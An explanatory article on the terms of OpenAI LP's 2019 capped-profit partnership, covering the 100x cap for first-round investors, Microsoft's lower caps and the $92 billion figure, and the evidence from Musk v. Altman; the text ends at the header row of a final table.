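# The terms of OpenAI LP's 2019 capped-profit structure

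## What was OpenAI LP, and why did a nonprofit create it?

OpenAI LP was the company through which OpenAI, the San Francisco laboratory that later released ChatGPT, first raised money from investors. OpenAI began in December 2015 as a charity, so it had no shares to sell. To get around this, it announced a limited partnership in March 2019, controlled by the charity, in which investors and employees could earn a return up to a fixed limit. For the first investors, the limit was 100 times what they put in. The charity would own everything above the limit. OpenAI called this a "capped-profit" company. OpenAI turned the partnership into a different kind of company in January 2023 but kept the caps until October 2025, when it replaced them with ordinary shares.

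The charity's mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. OpenAI's Charter, a statement of principles from April 2018, defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. That ambition helps explain the partnership's terms. OpenAI was asking investors to fund a technology that might, if it worked, create far more wealth than any of them could reasonably claim, and it wanted most of that wealth to go to the charity.

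### How a charity can control a partnership

A limited partnership is an old form of business, often used by venture capital and property funds. The general partner manages it, signs its contracts and is liable for all its debts. The limited partners contribute money or work, stay out of management and can lose only what they put in. Their partnership agreement sets how they share profits and when the general partner must pay money out. Delaware, where OpenAI formed its partnership, gives partners unusual freedom to set the agreement's terms. Limited partners can therefore supply nearly all of a partnership's money without having a vote on how the general partner spends it.

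American law lets a charity earn a profit but forbids it to distribute that profit to private persons. A charity may still own or control a business with private owners, so long as the arrangement serves the charity's purposes. The business pays its investors under its own contract, and the charity receives what the contract leaves to it. A charity that controls a partnership's general partner controls the partnership, however small its share of the money. This control is more secure than control through voting shares, because a general partner can admit any number of limited partners and still run the business, while a company that keeps selling new voting shares dilutes its existing shareholders.

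A separate company, OpenAI GP, L.L.C., stood between the charity, OpenAI, Inc., and the partnership. Charities often add such a layer because the general partner's unlimited liability then falls on a company with few assets of its own. OpenAI (2019) simplified this structure in its announcement, explaining that "general partner" in its paperwork meant OpenAI Nonprofit, its name for the charity, and that "limited partners" meant investors and employees. The charity's board was at the top of the structure and had eight members in March 2019, including three employees of the partnership: Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and Sam Altman. Only a minority of the board could hold a financial stake in the partnership at any one time, and members with a stake could not vote on decisions where the interests of the charity and the limited partners might conflict.

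OpenAI wrote that it knew of no existing legal structure that struck the right balance. Jared Birchall, who managed Elon Musk's money, saw the proposed terms in August 2018 and called them a "pretty plain vanilla for-profit structure" in an email. Musk was a co-founder of OpenAI and its largest early donor. He later accused its leaders of betraying its charitable purpose in the lawsuit *Musk v. Altman*, where the email became an exhibit. It appears in The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026). Birchall had a point about the form, which any fund manager would recognise, but it was unusual in that it capped what investors could earn and gave the rest to a charity.

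### Why OpenAI wanted investors

The first reason was the cost of computing. In 2017 OpenAI was training a program to play Dota 2, a competitive video game, and found that results kept improving as it added computing power. On 12 June Sutskever, its research chief, emailed Musk that the lab needed ten times as many graphics processors (GPUs) within one or two months. In a second email a month later, he set a target of 5,000 GPUs, up from 600. He estimated that they would cost at most $12 million to buy and $5–6 million to run over the next year. He also guessed that AGI would take less than $10 billion of hardware in total. OpenAI (2024) published both emails during its dispute with Musk.

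OpenAI's tax return for 2017, another exhibit on The Verge's list, reported revenue of about $33 million, mostly from contributions and grants. A charity of that size could just about afford the next batch of GPUs, but the $10 billion was about 300 times its yearly income.

Donations were not going to close that gap. When OpenAI launched, Musk promised to cover whatever others did not give towards a $1 billion commitment. Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* reports that Musk testified he gave roughly $38 million in quarterly donations and rent payments. In August 2017, during talks about OpenAI's future, he had Birchall withhold the usual $5 million quarterly donation.

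Fortune (2025) traced the new structure to Microsoft and other backers, who wanted a financial return and would not donate billions. This describes Microsoft's position fairly but is imprecise about the timing, since Microsoft invested its first $1 billion later in 2019, after OpenAI LP had been created. The investors OpenAI named in its announcement were Khosla Ventures, a venture capital firm, and the charitable foundation of LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman, who was also on OpenAI's board.

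At least one potential donor seems to have wanted OpenAI to stay a nonprofit. In September 2017, Shivon Zilis, who acted as a go-between for Musk and OpenAI, wrote to Musk that she had spoken with Altman. She said Altman had told her that Holden Karnofsky, then head of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, disliked the move to a for-profit and might give substantially more if OpenAI didn't make it. Her account is second-hand, and she mentioned no sum. It suggests that OpenAI had not exhausted donations when it turned to investors, though nobody appears to have been offering billions.

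Hiring was the other difficulty. A start-up that cannot match a large company's salaries offers shares instead, but OpenAI had none, so it offered stock in other companies. In February 2016 Brockman told Musk that new recruits were getting a salary of $175,000 and a yearly bonus of $125,000, which they could take as stock in Y Combinator, the start-up investor that Altman ran, or in SpaceX, Musk's rocket company. One candidate was then earning $800,000 a year at Facebook, much of it in stock, and another was getting $165,000 in cash and $600,000 in stock at Google. These figures come from *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*. By forming a partnership, OpenAI could offer employees interests in it, and its 2019 announcement promised them "startup-like equity".

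### The failed talks of 2017

By the summer of 2017, Musk, Altman, Brockman and Sutskever all thought that OpenAI needed some kind of for-profit arm, but they could not agree on who would run it. According to OpenAI, Musk demanded a majority of the shares, control of the board and the chief executive job, and walked away when the others refused.

A trial exhibit from September 2017, a table of proposed shareholdings, gives Musk 51.20 per cent and each of the other three 11.01 per cent. Birchall described it as the version Brockman and Sutskever were proposing. By his account, then, they too were offering Musk a majority stake, at least for a while. They seem to have cared more about how long his control would last. Zilis's notes from August record a non-negotiable demand for an "ironclad" agreement that nobody would hold absolute control over AGI after the first two or three years. Musk replied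 in September that he would "unequivocally have initial control" but that this would change quickly as the board grew. Brockman and Sutskever did not believe it would. Musk testified that, as the biggest backer, he expected a share to match.

That same month Musk had a new company registered to serve as the for-profit OpenAI. It was a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. When the others rejected his terms, he said he would stop funding them until they committed to staying a nonprofit. Two more ideas failed over the winter. Musk refused to support an initial coin offering (a sale of digital tokens), and the other founders turned down his proposal to attach OpenAI to Tesla, his car company. He left the board in February 2018.

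A limited partnership gives its backers no control. This had an obvious appeal to the people who remained, who had just spent months failing to agree on how much control a large backer should get.

OpenAI had formed the partnership about three months before Musk warned, in a December 2018 email, that it needed "billions per year immediately". OpenAI (2025) opened its account of the capped-profit company with that warning in its answer to Musk's lawsuit. The email is good evidence that Musk agreed about the scale of the problem, but it doesn't show why OpenAI acted when it did. The same court paper gives a better guide to OpenAI's reasons. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever thought AGI would require $10 billion, and the board was trying to attract that amount during 2018. The figure matches the ceiling in Sutskever's email of the year before.

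### From SummerSafe to OpenAI Global

Altman emailed Musk a term sheet for the partnership on 31 August 2018. OpenAI formed the partnership in Delaware on 19 September, under the name SummerSafe, L.P. OpenAI GP and Aestas, LLC, which later held the employees' interests, date from the same day. Brockman and Sutskever publicly announced the partnership as OpenAI LP on 11 March 2019. At the time, it employed about 100 people, most of OpenAI's staff, in research, safety and policy. The charity kept its governing role, its educational programmes and some policy work.

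| Entity | Legal form | Date formed | Role | Governing contract or charter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Inc. ("OpenAI Nonprofit"; the OpenAI Foundation since October 2025) | Nonprofit corporation | 8 December 2015 | Controls the entities below | Certificate of incorporation and bylaws |
| OpenAI GP, L.L.C. | Limited liability company | 19 September 2018 | The charity's vehicle for control: general partner, and manager of Aestas | LLC agreement |
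| OpenAI LP (first SummerSafe, L.P.; OpenAI OpCo, LLC since 23 January 2023) | Limited partnership, then limited liability company | 19 September 2018 | Employed most staff; investors and employees were its limited partners | Partnership agreement, until the 2023 conversion |
| OpenAI Global, LLC | Limited liability company | 28 December 2022 | Took outside investment after the 2023 reorganisation | Operating agreement |
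| Aestas, LLC | Limited liability company | 19 September 2018 | Held employees' interests | Operating agreement, restated 10 April 2023 |

The dates come from OpenAI's court answer. In it, OpenAI admitted Musk's allegation that the partnership began as SummerSafe, L.P. and became OpenAI OpCo, LLC in January 2023. It denied a nearly identical allegation that the company started as "OpenAI, L.P.", but used that description in its own counterclaims. The denial probably concerned only the original name, since the dates agree everywhere.

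The last column of the table matters because popular accounts often quote a 2023 operating agreement as though it were the 2019 partnership agreement. A limited liability company (LLC) has members instead of partners, and one or more managers may run it instead of a general partner. Its founding contract is an LLC agreement, usually called an operating agreement. The two kinds of agreement are easy to confuse because their wording can be so similar. The 2018 term sheet frees OpenAI to reinvest its cash "without any obligation to the Limited Partners", and the 2023 Aestas agreement has the same phrase with "Members" at the end. This match makes it likely, but does not prove, that the partnership agreement in between also had the clause. It does not help establish terms that OpenAI may have renegotiated during those years, such as the size of a cap.

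### What is public

As of early December 2026, no full copy of the partnership agreement is known to be public, so anyone who wants to know its terms has to rely on other documents, some of which are stronger evidence than others.

OpenAI's 2019 post is the company's own summary and includes pictures of two passages from its paperwork. The August 2018 term sheet, which predates the partnership by 19 days, is closer to a contract. But a term sheet sets out one side's proposal before the lawyers draft the final text, and it is normally not binding.

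The leaked pages of the agreement of Aestas, LLC (2023) come from a real, signed contract, though a later one that covers only employees. They are the cover, pages 45 to 53 and the signature page. They deal mostly with transfers, departures and vesting, and do not include the sections on dividing and paying out profits. The signature page gives a fair idea of who was in charge. Altman signed as chief executive of OpenAI GP, once for the manager and once for the members, for whom OpenAI GP held a power of attorney.

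The court papers in *Musk v. Altman* are another source. A party's allegations in them are argument. Its admissions are much stronger evidence because it can no longer easily dispute them. The two sides also agreed on a list of undisputed facts, which became an exhibit.

The trial in the spring of 2026 was the best chance yet for the partnership agreement to become public. The Verge's list of exhibits, which runs to 1 May, includes the term sheet twice but not the agreement. Lawyers introduced more exhibits the following week, so the agreement may have come out then. AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports that the case ended on 18 May, when the court dismissed Musk's claims because he had sued too late.

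A stock market listing could make more information public. Wehner (2026) reported in June, in *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*, that OpenAI had confidentially submitted a draft registration statement, the document a company must file before it sells shares to the public. OpenAI has since postponed the listing to the first half of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026). The statement must become public before any sale, but it might not include OpenAI's partnership agreement, because companies ordinarily attach the charter and contracts currently in force, and that agreement has not been in force for years.

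## How did the 100x cap on the first investors work?

The cap limited the total amount the partnership could pay a first-round investor to 100 times the original investment. It did not limit how much profit OpenAI could make or how much the company could be worth, so OpenAI's label, "capped-profit", is slightly misleading.

### From investment to payout

Each investor negotiated a cap with OpenAI before putting in any money, and one investor's cap did not determine another's. In its March 2019 announcement, OpenAI put the cap for its first round at 100 times the investment, which it called "commensurate with the risks in front of us". It expected lower multiples in later rounds but gave no formula for them. Zach Stein-Perlman and friends mistook 100x for a general rule of the company, an error Stein-Perlman later corrected in *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*. Stein-Perlman prefers to describe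 OpenAI as a company that "tends to negotiate profit caps with investors".

The investor then paid in its money, and OpenAI spent it. The investor got nothing back until the nonprofit's directors who had no stake in the partnership chose to make a distribution, and they were largely free not to. The investor's return therefore had a maximum, but no minimum and no date by which to expect it.

If the board distributed money, each partner would collect its share until the total it had received reached its cap. Its share of any further distribution would then go to others, and ultimately to OpenAI Nonprofit. An ordinary shareholder's returns have no such cap. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, all stockholders have shared proportionally in any increase in the company's value since the reorganisation of October 2025.

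The cap also did not depend on how long investors waited for their money. Earning 100 times an investment is a return of about 58 per cent a year over ten years, but only about 17 per cent a year over thirty. OpenAI did not mention any adjustment for inflation or delay in its announcement. If the board kept reinvesting the partnership's earnings profitably, the first investors' cap would stay the same while the money above it grew. Delay could therefore greatly reduce the investors' annual return and benefit the charity whose board decided when to pay them.

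### What a $10 million investment could earn

On the day of the announcement, TechCrunch illustrated the cap with the example of a $10 million investment. A 100x cap would limit the return on that investment to $1 billion.

Suppose an investor put in $10 million, so its cap is $1 billion. If its uncapped share of all the partnership's distributions would have come to $400 million, or 40 times its investment, it collects the full amount. If that share would have been $3 billion, it collects $1 billion and gives up the other $2 billion.

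| Investor's share without a cap | Investor collects | Multiple of the $10 million | Excess for OpenAI Nonprofit |
|---|---|---|---|
| $400 million | $400 million | 40x | Nothing |
| $1 billion | $1 billion | 100x | Nothing |
| $3 billion | $1 billion | 100x | $2 billion |

More generally, if *S* is the uncapped share, *I* the sum invested and *m* the multiple, the investor receives the smaller of *S* and *m* × *I*. The excess is the rest of *S*.

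The cap affects an investor's incentives only when its expected return is near or above the ceiling. An investor who expects to receive $400 million wants OpenAI to earn more, as an ordinary shareholder would. Once an investor is certain of receiving the $1 billion maximum, it has no financial reason to care whether OpenAI earns more, though it might care a great deal about being paid sooner.

In the first row of the table, the investor earns a fortyfold return, which would be excellent for almost any venture capital fund. Because that return is below the 100x cap, OpenAI Nonprofit would receive no excess.

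### The first investors

OpenAI indicated that other investors had joined Khosla Ventures and Reid Hoffman's foundation in the first round. Microsoft, which invested in July 2019, was not one of them. *How OpenAI, Founded to Keep Powerful A.I. Out of Corporate Hands* (Kahn, 2019) reported that OpenAI did not count Microsoft's investment as part of the initial round and declined to disclose its cap. Accounts that give Microsoft a 100x cap confuse its investment with the first round.

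Khosla Ventures' terms are the best known. Mathews (2023), in *Vinod Khosla details how much his venture firm had on the line*, reported that the firm wrote a $50 million cheque in 2019 and was OpenAI's first venture capital investor. Vinod Khosla, its founder, said the investment was twice as large as any other initial bet he had made in 40 years. He also said OpenAI's governance was so unusual that the deal was "almost impossible to diligence", or check properly in advance. Lazarus (2026), in *OpenAI’s original VC bet*, reported that the firm invested at a $1 billion valuation, which gave it a 5 per cent stake. Khosla sent his fund's investors a letter of apology acknowledging how "foolhardy" the deal looked.

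The 100x cap limited Khosla Ventures' return on its $50 million to $5 billion. The 5 per cent was presumably the firm's share of distributions before anyone reached a cap. If so, and if nobody else had ever invested, OpenAI would have had to distribute $100 billion before the firm reached its cap. The actual total would be higher, because later investors would reduce the firm's share of each distribution. With a 2.5 per cent share, for instance, the firm would reach its cap only after OpenAI had distributed $200 billion.

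Much less is public about Hoffman's terms. OpenAI did not announce how much his foundation put in. In an April 2018 email on The Verge's list of trial exhibits, Shivon Zilis told Musk that she expected the first round to be "largely Reid" money, with perhaps some companies as well. She wrote this almost a year before the announcement, so it does not show his actual share. Altman later remembered the contribution as critical, writing in October 2022 that Hoffman "supported us in a moment where no one else would". *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams* (Heath, 2026), a selection of evidence from the lawsuit, includes that exchange.

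In its announcement, OpenAI described caps as individually negotiated but gave a single figure for the whole first round. Every investor in the round probably got a 100x cap, though one or more of the unnamed investors may have accepted a lower one.

### What the public documents leave unclear

A partnership agreement would normally define which payments count towards a cap and the order in which the partners collect. Without the agreement, these points are open to argument, and some involve a lot of money.

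It is unclear whether the 100x includes the original investment. Investors usually calculate a "100x return" as total money out divided by money in, so an investor who put in $10 million would stop at $1 billion, of which $990 million is profit. Alternatively, the investor could get its $10 million back and then earn up to $1 billion on top. The August 2018 term sheet slightly supports this second reading, because its opening warning distinguishes between losing a "capital contribution" and failing to see "any return". But that is a general warning about risk and was probably not meant to define anything, so the usual meaning seems more likely. The difference is only 1 per cent of the ceiling at 100x, but it would matter at a much lower multiple, since a 6x cap with the original money on top is really a 7x cap.

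It is also unclear how the cap treated the proceeds of a sale. If a buyer acquired the whole partnership, the money would presumably reach the partners as a distribution and count towards their caps. OpenAI seems to have viewed money from a merger as a payout, since it wrote in the 2019 announcement that it was willing to merge with an organisation that shared its values even if this meant "reduced or zero payouts to investors".

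An investor might instead sell its interest, in which case the buyer would supply the money and the partnership would distribute nothing. OpenAI interests did change hands this way while the caps were in force. Mathews mentions a tender offer, an organised sale in which investors buy from existing holders, that was pending in December 2023. If the cap counted only distributions, Khosla Ventures could in theory have sold its stake for more than $5 billion, but it would have struggled to find a buyer. A buyer normally takes over the seller's limits along with its rights, and it makes no sense to pay more than $5 billion for a claim that can never yield more than that. The cap would therefore have held down the resale price whatever the agreement provided, unless buyers expected OpenAI to raise or remove it.

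The order of payment is the most important of these uncertainties. OpenAI wrote in 2019 that "any excess returns" would go to the nonprofit. This could mean that the nonprofit would collect a partner's excess as soon as that partner reached its cap, or that the excess would first go to the other partners and the nonprofit would collect only after all of them had reached their caps.

Suppose, for example, that two investors are each entitled to half of every distribution, one with a ceiling of $1 billion and the other with a ceiling of $200 million. If OpenAI distributes $1 billion in total, each investor's half is $500 million, which is $300 million more than the second investor can keep. If the nonprofit collects that excess at once, it gets $300 million and the first investor gets $500 million. If the nonprofit has to wait until both investors reach their ceilings, the first investor gets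 $800 million and the nonprofit gets nothing. The two rules give the same result only if OpenAI eventually distributes enough for both investors to reach their ceilings.

The evidence mostly favours the rule that pays investors first. OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), a letter to California's attorney general, described the charity's interest as "residual", which normally means what is left after everyone else has collected. Musk's lawyers, in a filing that Heath quotes, said that under the 2023 terms the nonprofit would receive only 2 per cent of profits until outside investors had collected their full returns, which the lawyers put at $261 billion in total. This is an opponent's summary of later terms, so it is only indirect evidence about the first round. Still, it would be odd if OpenAI had started with a rule more generous to the charity and no one had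 remarked on the change.

According to the same letter, OpenAI Nonprofit was itself one of the capped partners. In 2019 it transferred certain assets to the partnership in exchange for a capped stake, on top of its residual. OpenAI told the attorney general that an independent valuation had established the assets' fair market value and that the stake was worth that amount. The charity could thus receive money before any investor reached a cap. It would get no excess from the $10 million investor whose share came to $400 million, but it might still collect on its own stake. OpenAI did not give the size of this stake in the letter or explain whether it ranked ahead of, behind or alongside the investors.

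### The $500 billion figure

In November 2018, four months before the announcement, Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, had dinner with Altman and then emailed Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, about OpenAI's new structure. According to Musk's lawyers, who quoted the email in their filing, Scott told Nadella that the structure offered investment returns "capped at $500B". They also said Altman had explained that if OpenAI ever reached that amount, "the balance over that goes directly to the 501(c)3". A 501(c)(3) is a charity under American tax law, here OpenAI Nonprofit.

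Heath presents the $500 billion as the limit on returns from Microsoft's first $1 billion investment, which is almost certainly a mistake. That would be a cap of 500x, five times the first investors' cap, and the same filing gives Microsoft's actual cap as 2,000 per cent of its investment, or $20 billion. The $500 billion makes much more sense as a ceiling on the combined returns of all the investors.

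The $500 billion figure also roughly fits OpenAI's plans. With a 100x cap, investors who put in $5 billion could receive up to $500 billion. OpenAI said in its answer to Musk's lawsuit that its board was trying to attract $10 billion during 2018, and $500 billion would be an average return of 50x on that sum. An average below 100x would make sense if OpenAI meant to offer later investors less, but this is a guess, and Altman could just as well have been giving Scott a round number over dinner.

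A fixed limit on investors' combined returns would have been a stronger promise than the individual caps OpenAI announced. With individual caps alone, OpenAI can raise the combined ceiling by admitting another investor. With a fixed total of $500 billion, each new investor's cap would have to fit under that limit. OpenAI did not mention a total in March 2019, and the email does not establish that it ever put one in a contract.

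The quotation also needs some caution because Musk's lawyers chose it for a filing meant to show that OpenAI had abandoned its charitable purpose. They had good reason to pick a passage that made the investors' potential gains look enormous. They introduced Altman's explanation by remarking that OpenAI had yet to make any returns, and they changed some of his wording in brackets to fit their own sentence. There is no sign that they made anything up, and $500 billion would be a strange number to invent.

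### Was 100x a real limit?

TechCrunch reported worries that the new structure was "limited" in name only, since someone who invested $10 million would have to make $1 billion before the cap had any effect. It suggested that a cap of 10x or 20x could have achieved many of the same goals while still allowing huge returns, and compared OpenAI's promises to offering great terms on Martian real estate. Vice called the caps "extremely modest" and argued that OpenAI now existed partly to enrich venture capitalists, with no clear account of how its technology would generate the returns. The researcher Alex Irpan (2020), in *So Hey, That Open AI LP Thing*, wrote that reactions had ranged, "rather predictably", from "yeah makes sense" to outright disgust.

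Past venture capital returns supported the critics. Funds rarely make 100 times their money on an investment, so a cap at that level would not affect most investments. If OpenAI had grown into a good software company worth $20 billion, its first investors would have kept their entire share, as in any other start-up.

Brockman and Sutskever had anticipated the objection in the announcement, writing that if OpenAI succeeded, they expected it to generate "orders of magnitude more value" than it would owe its investors and employees. That July, after the Microsoft deal, OpenAI likewise told Kahn that AGI was certain to be worth many times the cap, so most of the value would go to humanity. On this view, the critics were judging the cap by the standards of an ordinary start-up. A 100x cap looks generous for a company that might be worth $20 billion, but it leaves almost all the value to the charity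 if the company might be worth trillions.

Sutskever gave a more practical defence in a Reddit comment that TechCrunch quoted. He wrote on the day of the announcement that OpenAI had "no way of staying at the cutting edge" of research without massively increasing its spending on computing. This explains why OpenAI needed investors, but it doesn't explain why those investors needed a cap as high as 100x.

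The risk explains more of the cap's size. If an investor believes that OpenAI has a 5 per cent chance of reaching its cap and will otherwise fail completely, a 10x cap returns half the investor's money on average, a 20x cap returns all of it, and a 100x cap returns five times as much. The right cap therefore depends heavily on the odds, and in early 2019 OpenAI had no products and told investors that it might never make a profit. Khosla's letter of apology suggests that he thought success was unlikely. Microsoft accepted a 20x cap only four months later, but it also received commercial rights that a venture fund could not have used. TechCrunch's suggestion was not unreasonable, but it would have been difficult to persuade OpenAI's existing investors to accept it.

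A more serious weakness in OpenAI's argument about AGI is that it shifts between two meanings of value. A technology can be worth trillions to its users while its maker earns far less, because competitors force prices down or the company gives much of it away. OpenAI Nonprofit's residual depended on the money the partnership earned and chose to distribute, so "orders of magnitude more value" for the world would not by itself have pushed any investor over its cap. OpenAI may have meant both kinds, since it wrote of value "monetary or otherwise", but only money could pass through the partnership to the charity.

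OpenAI's later valuations lend more support to its side of the argument. Lazarus puts the company's valuation in late February 2026 at $730 billion to $840 billion (the article mistakenly prints "million"). Even the lower figure is 730 times the valuation at which Khosla Ventures invested. At $730 billion, the firm's original 5 per cent stake would have been worth more than its old $5 billion cap unless it had been diluted to about 0.7 per cent or less.

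This comparison is rough. By then OpenAI had replaced the capped interests with ordinary shares, which are worth more to investors because their returns have no limit. A valuation is also only the price investors will pay, while the cap applied to distributions, and OpenAI could be valued very highly for years before it distributed anything. Even so, seven years later, the limit that critics in 2019 thought almost no company could reach looked attainable.

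## Were the caps for later investors lower?

The caps were lower for every later investor whose multiple is public. OpenAI capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment, then capped Microsoft's at 20 times for its July 2019 investment and 6 times for those in 2021 and 2023. This fits OpenAI's statement in March 2019 that it expected lower multiples in later rounds "as we make further progress". But the investments grew much faster than the multiples fell, so OpenAI promised investors far more money before the nonprofit would receive the remainder. The 2023 terms also let caps grow by 20 per cent a year, which would eventually have reversed the decline in multiples.

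### The caps, round by round

The firmest figures for Microsoft are in the judge's January 2026 ruling in *Musk v. Altman*, *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* (FindLaw). She included the dollar limits on Microsoft's first three investments in a largely undisputed factual record. Musk's lawyers gave the multiples in a filing that Heath quoted, and these match the judge's figures exactly.

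A trial exhibit lists early investors from the first round. According to The Next Web's *The University of Michigan invested 20 million dollars in OpenAI*, the university's stake had a target redemption value of $2 billion, 100 times its investment. The article mistakenly treats this ceiling as the stake's current worth. The exhibit also shows that Reid Hoffman contributed $50 million, an amount OpenAI had not announced.

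The charity's own stake was also capped, according to testimony at the trial. *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI* (Luciano-Adams, 2026) reported that David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School and an expert witness for Musk, said the charity had contributed intellectual property worth $60.8 million and could receive up to $6.08 billion for it, again 100x.

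| Date | Investor | Amount | Multiple | Most it could receive | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First round | Khosla Ventures | $50 million | 100x | $5 billion | The Next Web for the amount, OpenAI's 2019 announcement for the multiple |
| First round | Hoffman's Aphorism Foundation | $50 million | 100x | $5 billion | As above |
| First round | University of Michigan | $20 million | 100x | $2 billion | The Next Web |
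| First round | A Y Combinator fund | $10 million | 100x | $1 billion | As for Khosla Ventures |
| First round | Trust of Paul Buchheit, the creator of Gmail | $3 million | 100x | $300 million | As for Khosla Ventures |
| 2019 | OpenAI Nonprofit | $60.8 million in assets | 100x | $6.08 billion, plus the residual | Luciano-Adams |
| July 2019 | Microsoft | $1 billion | 20x | $20 billion | FindLaw, Heath |
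| March 2021 | Microsoft | $2 billion | 6x | $12 billion | FindLaw, Heath |
| 2021 | New investors in general | Not stated | "Single digits" | Not stated | Remark by Altman |
| January 2023 | Microsoft | $10 billion | 6x at first | $60 billion, rising 20 per cent a year from January 2025 | FindLaw, Heath |
| Late 2024 | Microsoft | $750 million | Not public | Not public | FindLaw |

Altman said in 2021 that the cap was "single digits now". He apparently meant the cap on new investments, since earlier investors had already negotiated their own multiples. The remark fits the 6x cap that Microsoft accepted that March, in a deal that neither company announced. The multiples for other funds that invested after the first round don't seem to be public.

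The figures also suggest that the caps included the original investment. A redemption is a payment that buys back an investor's interest, so a target of exactly $2 billion on Michigan's $20 million suggests that Michigan would have received $2 billion in total, including its original $20 million. Similarly, the judge described Microsoft as having rights to "redeem up to" $12 billion on its second investment. A 6x cap therefore probably limited the total payment to six times the investment, including the return of the investor's money.

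OpenAI explained the lower multiples by saying that progress would reduce the risk, and the caps are consistent with that. Ignoring the time it has to wait, an investor that expects either the full cap or nothing breaks even at a 1 per cent chance of success with a 100x cap, 5 per cent with a 20x cap and about 17 per cent with a 6x cap. OpenAI's prospects could easily have improved that much between early 2019 and 2021.

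But Microsoft's caps are hard to interpret because it also received commercial rights, including licences to OpenAI's technology and the exclusive right to supply OpenAI with cloud computing. These rights probably explain more of the drop from 100x to 20x within a few months than any research progress does. The drop from 20x to 6x is better evidence for OpenAI's explanation because both caps applied to Microsoft, although its commercial rights also expanded in 2021.

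The multiple was still 6x in January 2023, two months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. This is a little surprising, as ChatGPT was an instant success. It may be partly because negotiations had begun the previous summer, and partly because OpenAI was now asking for five times as much money.

### The mistaken 100x for Microsoft

Microsoft's return on its $10 billion investment was initially capped at $60 billion, though people often say that it had a 100x cap. Rose Chan Loui, who directs a centre on nonprofit law at UCLA, said so in a 2024 interview with the podcaster Rob Wiblin, and calculated that Microsoft could therefore earn $1 trillion. Transformer's *Is OpenAI being fair to its non-profit?* made the same mistake more broadly, giving 100x as the cap for investors and employees in general.

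The mistake was easy to make because the 100x cap was the only multiple in OpenAI's 2019 announcement. Musk's lawyers said that OpenAI later left the 20x cap out of its public announcement of the Microsoft deal because Microsoft asked it to.

Anyone who made this error would greatly undervalue the charity's residual. If Microsoft had held a 100x cap on all $13 billion it had invested by January 2023, it could have collected $1.3 trillion, about 14 times its real limit. The valuation mattered in 2024, when OpenAI was planning a restructuring that might require it to compensate the charity. Transformer reported that even valuation experts could not tell whether the charity was owed closer to $1 billion or $100 billion.

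### Where the $92 billion comes from

In January 2023 Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, sent its board a memo about the new investment. It gave a figure of $92 billion for the return on a total of $13 billion, which is simply the sum of Microsoft's three caps:

$20 billion + $12 billion + $60 billion = $92 billion

Microsoft's combined cap was thus about seven times its combined investment. Its multiple fell by 70 per cent between 2019 and 2023, but the maximum payout on a single investment tripled, from $20 billion to $60 billion, because the later investment was much larger.

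The $92 billion equals the sum of the caps, so it was the most that Microsoft could receive before any yearly increases, and we can't infer from it how much Microsoft expected to get. This is easy to miss in press reports from the trial in May 2026. Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026) treated the figure as a goal, and GeekWire treated it as a projection. Luciano-Adams used the contract's term, "target redemption amount", but explained it as an expected return.

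Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, made much the same point in testimony. When Musk's lawyer Steven Molo remarked that $92 billion was "not bad", Nadella told him to also write down "zero" or "negative". Nadella had an obvious interest in stressing the risk, but he was right that the agreement set a ceiling without promising any payment.

In an internal email about the 2019 investment, quoted by Musk's lawyers, Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, wrote that the cap was larger than 90 per cent of public companies. She presumably meant that $20 billion exceeded the market value of most listed firms. She called the limit neither "terribly constraining nor terribly altruistic" and considered the deal a good investment. The lawyers picked these phrases to help their case, but the full context probably wouldn't change their meaning much. Her view resembles that of critics who had said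 a few months earlier that OpenAI's returns were limited in name only, though the cap she was considering was one-fifth the size.

A lower multiple also did not necessarily make a cap more likely to take effect. Microsoft's 6x and 20x caps were not obviously tighter than Khosla Ventures' 100x cap. Musk's lawyers said that Microsoft would receive 49 per cent of OpenAI's profits under the 2023 terms. If that share held throughout, Microsoft would reach its $92 billion cap once OpenAI had distributed about $188 billion. Khosla Ventures would reach its cap once OpenAI had distributed $100 billion, before accounting for dilution.

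Microsoft's cap eventually began to look constraining. When OpenAI removed all caps in October 2025, Microsoft received a 27 per cent stake, whose value Fortune (2026) put at about $135 billion, well above $92 billion. Comparing uncapped shares with a capped claim is rough, but Microsoft, which in 2019 had thought its cap barely mattered, had a good deal to gain from its removal six years later.

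The caps covered only Microsoft's investments. The 2023 deal also split revenue 80–20 between the two companies, and it is unclear whether those payments counted towards the $92 billion. GeekWire mentioned a report of a $38 billion limit on OpenAI's revenue-sharing payments to Microsoft, but that limit comes from a later deal and is separate from the return caps.

### The 20 per cent yearly growth

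Under the 2023 terms, caps would rise by 20 per cent a year, compounded, from January 2025. OpenAI had not mentioned such increases in 2019. At that rate, a cap slightly more than doubles every four years, and Microsoft's 6x cap on its 2023 investment would pass 20x in 2031 and 100x in 2040.

It is not entirely clear whose caps would grow. The judge mentioned the increase only for Microsoft's $10 billion investment, with its $60 billion cap. In the trial reports, which draw on a footnote in Smith's memo, the increase applies to the full $92 billion. Schizer spoke of increases "for investors" in general, and The Economist reported in 2023 that the 100x cap would rise by 20 per cent a year.

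So the growth certainly covered Microsoft's 2023 investment, and very likely its two earlier ones. It probably covered other investors too, because OpenAI moved its outside investment into a new company, OpenAI Global, in January 2023, when it would have been natural to write one growth rule for everyone. The judge may have mentioned only the $60 billion because she was describing that deal. The table shows how much it matters which investments the growth covered, assuming that the first rise came in January 2025 and that OpenAI had paid nothing out. The last row starts from $275 billion, Schizer's figure for all the capped claims together.

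| What grows | Before 2025 | After one rise | After two | After three | After four (January 2028) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
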